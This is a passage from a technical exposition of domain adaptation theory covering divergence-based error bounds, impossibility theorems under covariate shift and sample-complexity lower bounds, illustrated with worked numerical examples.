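In other cases the divergence works much better than the weight ratio. Suppose the measuring device in the city reports only odd numbers from 1 to 99, the one in the country reports only even numbers from 2 to 100, and each device's readings are equally likely. No reading occurs in both places, so the weight ratio is zero, and no Cressie–Read ball around the source contains the target. But any interval contains as many odd readings as even ones, give or take one. Each reading has probability 2 percent on its device, so half the divergence for thresholds is 2 percent. If some threshold is right for both devices, any threshold that is perfect on the odd readings misclassifies at most one even reading.

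### Estimating the terms

The learner can estimate the source error from its labelled examples and the divergence from unlabelled source and target inputs. It cannot estimate λ without target labels, because λ includes the target error of g. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assume that λ is small, which is plausible in some applications. In their experiments on product reviews, for instance, a classifier that relies on generally positive and negative words should work for both books and kitchenware.

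Without shift no such assumption is necessary, since a large training sample reveals whether any classifier in H fits. With shift, as the 2006 paper points out, the true rule can match a classifier in H on the source and be far from every classifier in H on the target. (The section "Why covariate shift alone guarantees nothing" proves that the bound needs both the divergence and λ.)

The VC dimension d enters twice, once for each quantity that the learner estimates. With m labelled source examples and n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the two papers' estimates combine to give, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for every h in H,

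target error ≤ training error + √((4/m)(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))) + ½ div(samples) + 4√((2d ln(2n) + ln(2/δ))/n) + λ.

Here div(samples) is the divergence between the two unlabelled samples, computed from observed frequencies instead of probabilities. The first square root accounts for the difference between training error and source error. The second accounts for the error in estimating the divergence. It contains 2d because two labellings of the sample, one from h and one from h′, determine where the classifiers disagree. The number of possible disagreement patterns is therefore at most the square of the number of labellings, so its logarithm is at most twice the logarithm of the number of labellings.

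For d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the first square root falls to 5 percent with about 18 million labelled source examples, and the second with about 257 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Both numbers grow as d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, as the agnostic sample size does without shift. Shift adds ½ div(S, T) + λ to the error bound, however large the samples are, instead of multiplying the sample size as it does in the weight-ratio bound.

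To compute the divergence between two samples, the learner can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best available classifier has error e on equal numbers of source and target inputs, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The 2006 paper reports a divergence of 1.796 between financial news (the source) and biomedical abstracts (the target), so a classifier could identify the origin of a text with an error of about 5 percent.

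Strictly, the classifier that tells source from target should be the best one in HΔH. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so both experimental studies train an ordinary linear classifier and use its error. This makes the estimate of the divergence too low, whereas a guarantee requires an estimate at least as high as the true value. The estimates are more useful for ranking sources. On the product reviews, the estimated penalty for training on books or DVDs and testing on clothing was well above one half, so the bound allowed a higher error than random guessing would give. But the more distant sources did lead to higher target errors.

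### Why a richer class can make the bound empty

Adding classifiers to H can only lower λ, because there are more candidates for g, and can only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs of classifiers that might disagree. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. If H contains only the constant classifiers "always 0" and "always 1", the divergence is zero for all pairs of distributions. If H contains every possible classifier, half the divergence is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

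The devices with odd and even readings show what happens in between. Let H consist of the classifiers that give label 1 to at most q separate intervals, a class of VC dimension 2q. Two of these classifiers can disagree on up to 2q intervals, and each interval contributes up to 2 percentage points, so half the divergence is 4q percent until it reaches 100. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 to the readings 1–10, 21–30, 41–50, 61–70 and 81–90, and label 0 to the others. Fitting it then takes five intervals. For the classifier with the smallest source error, the terms of the bound are as follows:

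| Intervals q | VC dimension d | Source error | λ | ½ div(S, T) | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 80% | 4% | 124% |
| 3 | 6 | 20% | 40% | 12% | 72% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The bound is lowest for the smallest class that contains the true rule. Larger classes fit no better and have a larger divergence, and at q = 25 the bound is vacuous. The bound overstates the possible error on the even readings, but that error can still be large. A classifier that is perfect on the odd readings can misclassify up to 18 percent of the even ones if it has five intervals, and up to 58 percent if it has 25, because it can put the extra intervals wherever they misclassify no odd reading.

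*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same effect with points in the plane. When source and target points are mixed, a linear classifier fails to separate them, but a nonlinear one largely succeeds. The two distributions are therefore close when compared through the linear class but far apart through the nonlinear one.

The photographs of cats and dogs with a red top-left pixel become an extreme case if the pixel is yellow in every target picture. Any H that contains both "name the animal" and the rule that depends on the pixel then has a divergence of 2, because the two rules disagree on every target picture and on no source picture. The joint error is zero, because the first rule is always right, but the bound on target error is still 100 percent for both rules. Aaronson and colleagues object that the divergence can be maximal in cases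 like this one, where nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail. In their view, the divergence is almost never small in the cases that matter in practice.

The objection is fair for a class as rich as neural networks. If H contained only classifiers that ignore the pixel, and the two distributions of pictures differed only in that pixel, the divergence would be zero. So the bound depends on ruling out the wrong classifiers in advance, which the section "Assumptions about structure that allow learning beyond the training inputs" covers.

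### The discrepancy distance

The HΔH-divergence applies to classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends it to other losses, such as squared error in regression. The paper defines the discrepancy distance as the largest difference, over all pairs h and h′ in H, between the average loss of h measured against h′ in the source and the same average in the target. If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence.

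They also replace the VC dimension in the estimation error with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise on the sample at hand. One assigns +1 or −1 to each input by coin toss, finds the member of H that correlates best with these signs, and averages the correlation over all possible tosses. The VC dimension describes the hardest possible set of inputs, whereas the Rademacher complexity describes the inputs that actually occurred. If a million inputs took only ten distinct values, no class could fit random signs on them well, whatever its VC dimension. For classification, with R the Rademacher complexity of H on m source inputs, the discrepancy between the source and this sample is at most

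4R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The same holds for the target with n inputs, and the triangle inequality then connects source and target through the two samples.

Mansour and colleagues prove a different bound on target error as well. Let s be the best classifier in H for the source and t the best for the target. An error of h on the target implies an error of t or a disagreement between h and t. Moving that disagreement from target to source costs at most the discrepancy, and in the source one can compare h with t by way of s. This gives

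target error of h ≤ target error of t + S(h ≠ s) + S(s ≠ t) + discrepancy.

This bound is tighter when the same classifier is best for both distributions and has a substantial error. Suppose the source and target distributions are identical, and 20 percent of the labels in each are wrong at random. The best classifier then has an error of 20 percent. The new bound on that error is also 20 percent, while the bound with λ includes the noise three times and gives 60 percent.

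The new bound can also be the larger one. Suppose s and t have source errors of 10 and 11 percent, on entirely different inputs, and t makes no target errors. Without the discrepancy term, the bound with λ is at most 22 percent for h = t. The new bound is 42 percent, because it counts twice the 21 percent of source inputs on which s and t disagree.

Neither bound removes the need for target labels. The target error of t is as unobservable as λ, and so is the identity of t. Redko and colleagues find a term of this kind in about two thirds of the bounds in their overview. (A condition called shift multiaccuracy removes one of the error terms, as "Learners that may refuse to predict" explains.)

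### Representations that make source and target look alike

The bound suggests learning a representation, a function that converts each input into a list of features before classification. If source and target inputs look alike in these features and a classifier that uses them still has a small source error, the first two terms of the bound are both small. Many systems are designed to find such a representation with two neural networks. One computes the features, and the other predicts from them whether an input came from the source or the target. The first is trained to increase the second's error.

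Early experiments on labeling each word in the financial and biomedical texts with its part of speech supported this idea. With the original three million features, the divergence was 1.796 and the target error was 25.3 percent. Structural correspondence learning, a method that relates features through words common in both kinds of text, lowered the divergence to 0.211 and the error to 21.6 percent. A random projection onto 200 features gave almost the same divergence, 0.223, but its target error was 56.1 percent because it also destroyed the information needed for the task.

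That failure was visible in the training error. Zhao and colleagues construct one that is not. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The classifier that gives label 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 is right about both, so λ is zero for the class of intervals. Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so their divergence is zero. But the source now has label 1 above 1/2 and the target has label 1 below it. Whatever label a classifier gives to a point, it is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so

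source error + target error = 1.

A learner that fits the source perfectly is therefore wrong about every target input. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the representation has raised λ from 0 to 1. The bound was also 100 percent before the change, since an interval can contain all target inputs and no source inputs. It was 100 percent then because of the divergence, which the learner can estimate, and is now 100 percent because of λ, which the learner can't estimate.

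*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a second example, in which the learner cannot tell a good representation from a bad one. Source inputs lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants of a square, target inputs lie in the lower-left and upper-right quadrants, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Keeping only the vertical coordinate makes source and target look identical and allows a perfect classifier for both. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate also makes them look identical, and the rule "1 on the left" is perfect on the source but wrong on every target input. The labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs fit both representations equally well, even though covariate shift holds for the original inputs.

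Johansson and colleagues also prove that these examples are instances of the trade-off between small and large classes. Classifiers that use only the representation form a subset of H. Moving to that subset may reduce the divergence and never increases it, but λ either rises or stays the same.

When the labels have different frequencies in source and target, making the inputs look alike necessarily causes errors. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the Jensen–Shannon distance J, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Compare the true source labels with the predicted source labels, these with the predicted target labels, and these in turn with the true target labels. The first and last distances are at most the square roots of the source and target errors. The middle one is at most the distance between the two distributions of features, since the predictions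 depend only on the features. The triangle inequality then gives

J(labels) ≤ J(features) + √(source error) + √(target error),

and therefore, if J(labels) is at least J(features),

source error + target error ≥ ½ (J(labels) − J(features))².

Suppose half the city patients and a tenth of the rural patients have a disease. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the bound implies that a classifier's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 7.3 percent. In this case of perfect alignment, a direct count gives a much stronger result. The classifier must predict the disease equally often in both groups, but the true frequencies differ by 40 percentage points, so the error rates add up to at least 40 percent. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the city is then wrong about at least 40 percent of rural patients.

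Alignment can fail even when the label frequencies are equal. In the example with the two uniform distributions, half the labels are 1 in both source and target, so the lower bound is zero, but the two errors still add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks of this kind to recognise digits across three image collections with different label frequencies. In all four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The theory predicts this decline when there is too much alignment, but the experiment doesn't isolate label frequency as the cause.

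### Attempts to replace the joint error

Because λ hides these failures, Zhao and colleagues propose a bound without it. They replace λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, taken over source or target inputs, whichever average is smaller. Under covariate shift this difference is zero, so only source error and a divergence would remain in the bound.

The theorem requires the labelling rules to belong to the class that defines the divergence, but its statement omits this condition. For example, suppose H contains only the two constant classifiers, the source and target inputs do not overlap, and a single rule labels all source inputs 0 and all target inputs 1. The classifier "always 0" has no source error, the divergence is zero and the two domains share the same rule, so the bound is zero, yet the classifier's target error is 100 percent.

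Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also point out that the difference between the source and target labelling rules can take any value where the inputs do not overlap, because the source has no labelling rule for target inputs. In the example with the two uniform distributions, Zhao and colleagues calculate a difference of one half by extending the source rule "label 1 above −1/2" to the target. But the rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" fits the source equally well and gives a difference of zero.

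Chen and Xia instead compare labels at nearby inputs. They use optimal transport to pair source inputs with target inputs while keeping the distances between them small. They then average the difference in labels over these pairs. This average is well defined even when the two distributions do not overlap, and they show how to estimate it from samples. Their bound requires the learned function to change gradually with its input, so it suits functions that output a score better than classifiers that jump from 0 to 1. Estimating the difference in labels also requires labelled examples from the target.

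## Why covariate shift alone guarantees nothing

The bound on target error contains the source error, the divergence and the joint error λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either of the last two terms, whatever the learner does. The learner receives m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. It can use any procedure, not just plain ERM, and the classifier it returns need not belong to H.

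### The alternating points

The examples are points on a line, spaced a small step ξ apart. The target distribution is uniform over the first N even multiples of ξ (0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on), all with label 1. The source distribution is uniform over the first N odd multiples (ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on), all with label 0. H consists of the thresholds on this line.

Covariate shift holds because the same rule, "1 on even multiples, 0 on odd ones", is correct for both distributions. H does not contain that rule, but it contains a perfect classifier for each distribution separately. A cut-off at zero labels every point 0, which is correct for the source, and a cut-off beyond the last point labels every point 1, which is correct for the target.

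Half the divergence is 1/N, for the same reason as with the measuring devices that report odd and even readings. A threshold with k target points below it has k or k − 1 source points below it. It misclassifies those source points and the N − k target points above it, so its source and target errors add up to 1 or 1 − 1/N. The smallest possible sum, λ, is therefore 1 − 1/N.

| Quantity | Formula | N = 6 | N = 1,000 |
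|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest source error in H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest target error in H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ div(S, T) | 1/N | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Joint error λ | 1 − 1/N | 83.3% | 99.9% |
| Target error of a threshold that fits the source | at least 1 − 1/N | 83.3% | 99.9% |

The bound on target error is correct here but useless, because half the divergence plus λ always equals 100 percent. A smaller step lowers the divergence by making the two sets of inputs harder to tell apart using H, but it also raises λ, and the learner can observe only the drop in divergence.

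### A small divergence is not enough

In this example ERM fails, but a learner that always answers 1 would succeed. The theorem shows that no learner can be right in all such cases. Suppose that H has finite VC dimension and that there are infinitely many possible inputs. For every η > 0, however small, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labelling rule has these properties:

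- the divergence is at most η,
- covariate shift holds,
- with probability at least 1/2, the learner's target error is at least 1/2.

The two input distributions are fixed first, and only the labelling rule depends on the learner and the sample sizes. A learner can therefore know both distributions exactly and still fail.

For thresholds, the proof uses the alternating points with two candidate rules, f₀ and f₁. Both give the source points label 0, but f₀ gives all target points label 0 and f₁ gives them label 1. Covariate shift holds under either rule.

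The learner's data consist of source points with label 0 and target points without labels. Every possible data set has the same probability under f₁ as under f₀, so the data contain no evidence about which rule is true. Let h be the classifier that the learner returns for a particular data set. On each target point, h agrees with exactly one of the two rules, so

target error of h under f₀ + target error of h under f₁ = 1.

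At least one of these errors is 1/2 or more, so every data set is bad for the learner under f₀, f₁, or both. The probabilities of a bad data set under f₀ and under f₁ therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. The corresponding rule serves as the true one in the theorem. If the learner tosses coins, the same argument works with the tosses counted as part of the data.

The rule on which the learner fails may depend on the sample size, but it is always f₀ or f₁. The learner therefore fails on at least one of them at infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data does not eventually solve the problem. No learner does better than guessing in the worst case, either. Its average errors under f₀ and f₁ also add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2, the average error from tossing a coin for each input.

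The joint error λ is 1 − 1/N under f₁ but 0 under f₀, where the threshold that always outputs 0 is correct everywhere. ERM succeeds under f₀, as the bound guarantees. A learner can avoid failing under f₁ only by failing under f₀, where the divergence and λ are both small.

This differs from the setting of the "no free lunch" theorems, where every labelling of the inputs is equally likely and so no learner is better than another. In that setting, according to *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), the labels form an incompressible table, so even interpolation is impossible. Here the learner may know that all target points have the same label, and a single labelled target example would be enough to determine which. The paper similarly notes that two smooth functions can both be simple and fit the training region, yet differ outside it.

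### What the theorem requires of the VC dimension

The construction needs two disjoint sets of inputs that no classifier in H can separate well. Ben-David and colleagues state this requirement as H having a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs, and they sketch the proof for thresholds. For other classes, one can split 2N inputs at random into N for the source and N for the target.

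By Sauer's lemma, at most about (2eN/d)^(2d) subsets of these inputs can be the set on which two classifiers in H disagree. A random split divides any one of these subsets nearly evenly. If N is large enough, some split divides all of them nearly evenly, which makes the divergence small. This requires N of order d/η², up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 1,000, about 19 million inputs on each side of the split are enough to reduce half the divergence to 5 percent.

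The same comparison of two random samples proves that a class of finite VC dimension is learnable without shift. Such a class divides the inputs in too few ways to distinguish two large random samples. For this reason, it generalises well within one distribution, and the divergence can be small even when source and target have no input in common.

If H shattered all 2N inputs, then for every split, two of its classifiers would disagree on exactly the source points. The divergence would then be 2, and the construction would fail.

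### A small joint error is not enough

The companion theorem also assumes covariate shift, but with a small λ instead of a small divergence. For every η > 0, there are again a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and all m and n, some labelling rule satisfies λ ≤ η but leaves the learner with a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

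Ben-David and colleagues prove this for classes that behave like thresholds on some set of inputs, meaning that the subsets the classifiers label 1 are nested and there are at least three of them. Thresholds and halfspaces qualify. For the statement given here, any three different classifiers are enough. For any input x, at least two of the three give x the same label. Since those two are different, they disagree on some other input z. Suppose every source example is x with the label they agree on, and every target input is z. Then λ is zero whichever of the two is the true rule. The learner never sees a label for z, so under one of the two rules it is wrong about every target input.

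The photographs of cats and dogs are one such example if the pixel is yellow in every target picture. The joint error is then zero whether or not the true rule depends on the pixel. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is no better here, because its term for the disagreement between the best source and target classifiers can also be zero.

The construction in the 2010 paper is less extreme because the target inputs lie among source inputs. For example, let 97 percent of the source inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 0.97, with label 1, and 2 percent between 0.97 and 0.99, with label 0. The remaining 1 percent lie on the odd multiples of a tiny step between 0.99 and 1, with label 1, and the target is uniform on the even multiples in that same interval. If the target labels are 1, the threshold that always answers 1 has a source error of 2 percent and no target error. If the target labels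 are 0, the threshold that answers 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it has a source error of 1 percent and no target error. So λ is at most 2 percent in both cases, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

Each target input in this construction has source inputs with label 1 right beside it. That suggests label 1 only to someone who assumes that neighbouring inputs usually have the same label, which follows neither from covariate shift nor from a small λ. (The same paper's examples about reweighting come up in "Reweighting the training examples".)

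The bound in the previous section shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it can't replace either condition and adds nothing when both hold. But this conclusion concerns only the divergence and λ. Covariate shift is useful when the weight ratio is positive, because some source examples then give correct labels for target inputs.

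### The objection that source and target do not overlap

In the constructions above, no input occurs in both source and target, so covariate shift holds only vacuously. Many people who assume covariate shift also assume that every target input can occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving every target input a very small source probability does not change the phenomenon.

For the alternating points, suppose that the target points together have source probability C, spread evenly over them, and the odd multiples have the rest. The weight ratio is then exactly C. A single labelled example of a target point now distinguishes f₀ from f₁. But m source examples include no such point with probability (1 − C)^m, and in that case the argument works as before. Under one of the two rules, therefore,

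P[ target error ≥ 1/2 ] ≥ ½ (1 − C)^m.

To keep this probability below δ, the learner needs about ln(1/(2δ))/C examples. For δ = 0.01, that is 3.9 million examples if C is one in a million, and 3.9 billion if C is one in a billion. If the learner knows that f₀ and f₁ are the only candidates, ln(1/δ)/C examples are enough, which is 4.6 million when C is one in a million. The general bounds for a small weight ratio depend on 1/C in the same way.

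With overlap, the learner can eventually succeed on each pair of distributions, whereas without it there is a single pair on which the learner fails at every sample size. But even with overlap, no sample size is enough for all pairs, since C can always be smaller. The paper's definition of a sufficient condition requires sample sizes that work for every pair satisfying the condition, so covariate shift with overlap is still insufficient.

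*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) distinguishes the same two cases for a countably infinite set of inputs. If H is finite and every input has positive source probability, any two different classifiers in H disagree on an input that eventually appears in the training data. Enough examples therefore rule out every wrong classifier, whatever the target distribution. If some inputs have zero source probability, learning can fail at every sample size, even when infinitely many others have positive probability.

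ERM can still fail even with overlap. Suppose f₁ is the true rule and C is below 1/2. Raising the cut-off past more points corrects errors on target points, which are rare in the source, but causes errors on odd multiples, which are common there, so the best threshold for the source still has at most one target point below its cut-off. As the sample grows, ERM's target error therefore approaches 1 − 1/N, even though the sample eventually contains every target point with its correct label. This is the agnostic problem described earlier for the old and new scanners.

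The samples may share no inputs even when the distributions overlap. Ben-David and colleagues note that when possible inputs far outnumber examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples. If none does, any labels on the two samples are consistent with covariate shift, so the data provide no test of that assumption.

If only part of the target lies outside the source, the argument applies only to that part. When a fraction q of target inputs never occurs in the source, the learner's errors on those inputs under two opposite labellings add up to q, so its target error is at least q/2 under one of them. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies procedures that either certify a low error or decline to. It finds that no valid certificate is possible when the probability that a target input lies outside the source's support exceeds a threshold, "with no role for sample sizes".

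A high weight ratio isn't always enough either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of samples required can grow with the number of possible inputs, even under very strong assumptions, as the next section explains.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Another objection is that real problems are rarely as hard as these constructions. Pagnoni and colleagues raise this objection to a related lower bound, arguing that one hard instance does not make every instance hard and that whole subclasses of problems may be easy. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports a similar objection to no-free-lunch theorems, which is that real data are unlikely to follow their worst case, a uniform distribution over inputs.

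The theorems show that covariate shift and a small divergence hold both under f₀, where ERM makes no errors, and under f₁, where it is almost always wrong. The objection is right that they do not show that learning usually fails. But expecting f₀ rather than f₁ requires a further assumption, and a guarantee has to include it.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) assigns probabilities to the possible problems. Each problem consists of a source distribution of inputs, a target distribution of inputs, and a true classifier that is the same for both. A problem is drawn from this prior, which the learner knows, and the learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Its performance is its target error averaged over the prior, so improbable problems have little effect on this average.

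The best learner uses the data to update the prior, then gives each input the label that is most probable under the posterior. If that label has posterior probability 0.8 at a target input, the learner errs there with probability 0.2. Averaging this error probability over target inputs gives e*, the smallest expected error that any learner can achieve given those data.

Dong and colleagues measure difficulty by the "posterior target label uncertainty" U, the average entropy of the label at a target input under the posterior. With two labels, U runs from 0 bits, when the data settle every target label, to 1 bit, when every target label is a fair coin toss. If a learner has expected error e for the observed data, Fano's inequality, which relates errors to entropy, gives

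U ≤ H(e) ≤ 2√(e(1 − e)),

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability e. Squaring and rearranging gives e ≥ U²/4 + e². Since e is at least e*, every learner has

e ≥ U²/4 + e*².

One of their examples uses thresholds. Target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the true cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The source is uniform between −2 and 2 except for a gap in the middle. The wide gap runs from −1 to 1 and the narrow gap from −1/2 to 1/2. With unlimited source data, the learner can locate any cut-off outside the gap exactly. If the cut-off lies in the gap, the best guess is zero. The results compare with the worst-case theory as follows:

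| Quantity | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from divergence and λ, with no source error | 100% | 66.7% |
| Best learner's error for the worst cut-off | 50% | 25% |
| Best learner's average error over all cut-offs | 25% | 6.25% |
| The same average when the cut-off lies in the gap | 25% | 12.5% |
| Uncertainty U when the cut-off lies in the gap | 0.72 bits | 0.36 bits |

For cut-offs in the gap, the entropy lower bound is 19.3 percent for the wide gap and 4.8 percent for the narrow one. The bound is correctly higher for the harder problem, but it is loose for the easier one, the narrow gap. It is also no easier to compute than e*, because both require the posterior.

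Uncertainty also has the advantage that it depends on the direction of transfer, while the divergence is the same in both directions. If we swap source and target in the example with the wide gap, every target input lies beyond all possible cut-offs, and the learner makes no errors. Dong and colleagues illustrate this asymmetry with distributions on arcs of a circle.

A prior can also make unlabelled target inputs informative. In another of their examples, the true classifier is a line through the origin of the plane. The source inputs lie on a vertical segment through the origin, so their labels show which side of the line has label 1 but nothing about its slope. The target inputs lie on a second vertical segment, and under the prior the line always passes through the midpoint of that segment. The learner can therefore estimate the slope from unlabelled target inputs, and its error approaches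 zero as their number grows, even though the divergence has its maximum value of 2. The impossibility theorems don't apply because they use two candidate rules that share a distribution of target inputs, whereas here each such distribution determines the line.

The average-case guarantee depends on the quality of the prior. For the alternating points, suppose the prior gives f₁ a probability of 1 percent and f₀ the rest. Both rules make the data equally probable, so the posterior equals the prior after any number of examples. The best learner always answers 0 and has an average error of 1 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.08 bits. But if f₁ is true, the learner is wrong about every target point. Without shift, a large sample would correct such a poor prior, but here no amount of source data can.

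A uniform prior does not help either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers one over all possible labellings of a finite set of inputs. After any number of labelled examples, all labels remain equally probable at each unseen input, so with two labels even the best learner errs half the time on unseen inputs. Averaging over problems improves on the worst case only if, under the prior, the labels of unseen inputs depend on the labels of seen inputs or on the input distribution.

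Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify the prior precisely. They suggest that practitioners may be able to do so when related graphical models describe the source and the target, such as two Bayesian networks with a common structure.

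## When a class of VC dimension 1 still needs samples that grow with the number of possible inputs

The impossibility theorems in the previous section use target inputs that the source produces rarely or never. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that learning can also be hard when the source covers the target well. In their setting, covariate shift holds and the weight ratio C is at least 1/2, so no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. The learner also knows a class H of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target.

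Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, and let ε + δ be less than 1/2. With m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ in all such cases unless

m + n ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|).

For |X| = 10¹² and ε = δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.6 · 10¹²), or about 775,000. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives a full proof with a slightly different constant, which raises this figure to about 833,000. In both versions, the required number grows without limit as |X| grows, even when d, C, ε and δ are fixed.

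### The hard case

Suppose a country has two parties with equally many supporters. All the supporters of one party read a certain newspaper, and nobody else does. An input is a citizen's identity number, which reveals nothing about the citizen, and the label is 1 for one party and 0 for the other. The source is uniform over all citizens, and the target is uniform over the newspaper's readers. A pollster gets the identity numbers and parties of m random citizens, but only the identity numbers of n random readers. The pollster must determine which party the readers support.

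This problem meets all the conditions of the theorem:

- Covariate shift holds, because a citizen's party is the same in the poll and in the readership.
- Each reader has probability 1/|X| in the source and 2/|X| in the target, so C = 1/2.
- H consists of "always 0" and "always 1". It can give either label to a single input but never different labels to two inputs, so d = 1. One of its two classifiers is right about every reader.

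If the pollster could ask a single reader, the answer would show which of the two constant classifiers is right about the readers. The HΔH-divergence is also zero, because the two classifiers disagree on every input in both distributions. But the one that is right about the readers is wrong about half the citizens, so the joint error λ is 50 percent. Either classifier also has a source error of 50 percent, so the bound, which adds source error, half the divergence and λ, is 100 percent.

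### Why only repeated inputs help

Urner's proof starts from a simpler question, called the Left/Right problem. Sample L comes from one distribution, sample R comes from another, and the task is to decide which of the two distributions produced a third sample, M. Here the two distributions are uniform over the two halves of the input set, which correspond to the supporters of the two parties.

Any learner that succeeds in the hard case can also solve this problem. We set aside one input p from M, chosen at random, and use the rest of M as the unlabelled target sample. For each example in the labelled source sample, we toss a coin and take either the next input from L, with label 1, or the next input from R, with label 0. We then run the learner and use the label its classifier gives p as the answer. The learner fails with probability at most δ, and otherwise its classifier mislabels a random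 target input with probability at most ε, so the answer is wrong with probability at most ε + δ.

Since identity numbers follow no pattern, only repeated inputs give the learner any information. If L and R have the same size and no input occurs twice in any of the samples or across them, the data are equally probable whether M came from the first distribution or the second, and the learner can only guess. The number of draws needed for a repeat can be estimated as in the birthday problem. Two people in a group of 23 probably share one of the 365 birthdays, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of people. With 10¹² possible inputs, a repeat becomes likely after about 1.2 million draws.

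A variant of the hard case shows how the burden can be divided between the two samples. Suppose the identity numbers come in consecutive pairs, each with one supporter of each party, and a coin toss decides which of the two is which. If no pair appears in both the source and the target sample, the data are equally probable whichever party reads the newspaper. A given source example and a given reader belong to the same pair with probability 2/|X|. Including the reader whose party the learner has to predict, there are m(n + 1) combinations of a source example and a reader, so

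average target error ≥ ½ (1 − 2m(n + 1)/|X|).

A learner that meets the guarantee has an average error of at most ε + δ, and therefore needs

m(n + 1) ≥ ½ (1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|.

For |X| = 10¹² and ε = δ = 0.1, the product must be at least 300 billion:

| Labelled source examples m | Fewest unlabelled target inputs n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 million |
| 100,000 | 3 million |
| 547,723 | 547,722 |
| 100 million | 2,999 |
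| 300 billion | 0 |

The third row has the smallest total, about 1.1 million. In the last row the learner has no target inputs, so it must learn individual citizens' parties instead.

In this example, a little more than twice the numbers in the third row are enough. The learner looks for a citizen who appears in both samples and gives that citizen's label to everyone, or guesses if there is no such citizen. With about 1.27 million examples of each kind, it is right with probability 90 percent. The total number of examples needed in the hard case is therefore on the order of the square root of |X|.

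The lower bound on the error is an average over the coin tosses, so it does not depend on a few unlucky arrangements of the labels. With 100,000 examples of each kind, the average error is still at least 49 percent. Averaging over problems, as Dong and colleagues do, therefore does not make the task easier under this prior. They credit Ben-David and Urner with an early hint that the difficulty of learning depends on how the two input distributions and the true classifier are linked. With unlimited data, the learner would know every reader's party and Dong and colleagues' measure of uncertainty would be zero, whereas no amount of data was enough for the alternating points.

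The growth does not stop when labels vary smoothly over a continuous space. Suppose the inputs fill a cube of side 1 in k dimensions, and the probability of label 1 changes by at most L per unit of distance. The points of a grid with spacing 1/L can still have any labels, and there are (L + 1)^k of them. For L = 9 and k = 12 that is 10¹² points, so the figure of 775,000 applies again. (In few dimensions smoothness is a real help, as "Assumptions about structure that allow learning beyond the training inputs" explains.)

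### Which distribution the class fits

This lower bound seems to contradict the earlier result that, in the realizable case, on the order of d/(εC) source examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 1, C = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives 1,284 examples, regardless of the number of possible inputs.

The earlier result differs in assuming that one classifier in H labels both source and target correctly. In the newspaper example, H contains a perfect classifier for the readers (the target), but each of its two classifiers mislabels half the citizens (the source). Ben-David treats these as two kinds of prior knowledge. Under source realizability, the learner knows a class that fits the source perfectly, and the earlier result applies if C is positive. Under target realizability, the learner knows only a class that fits the target. The source labels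 can then be arbitrarily complex, and most of them may be unrelated to the target rule. In the poll, both constants make about the same number of mistakes, so ERM picks one more or less at random.

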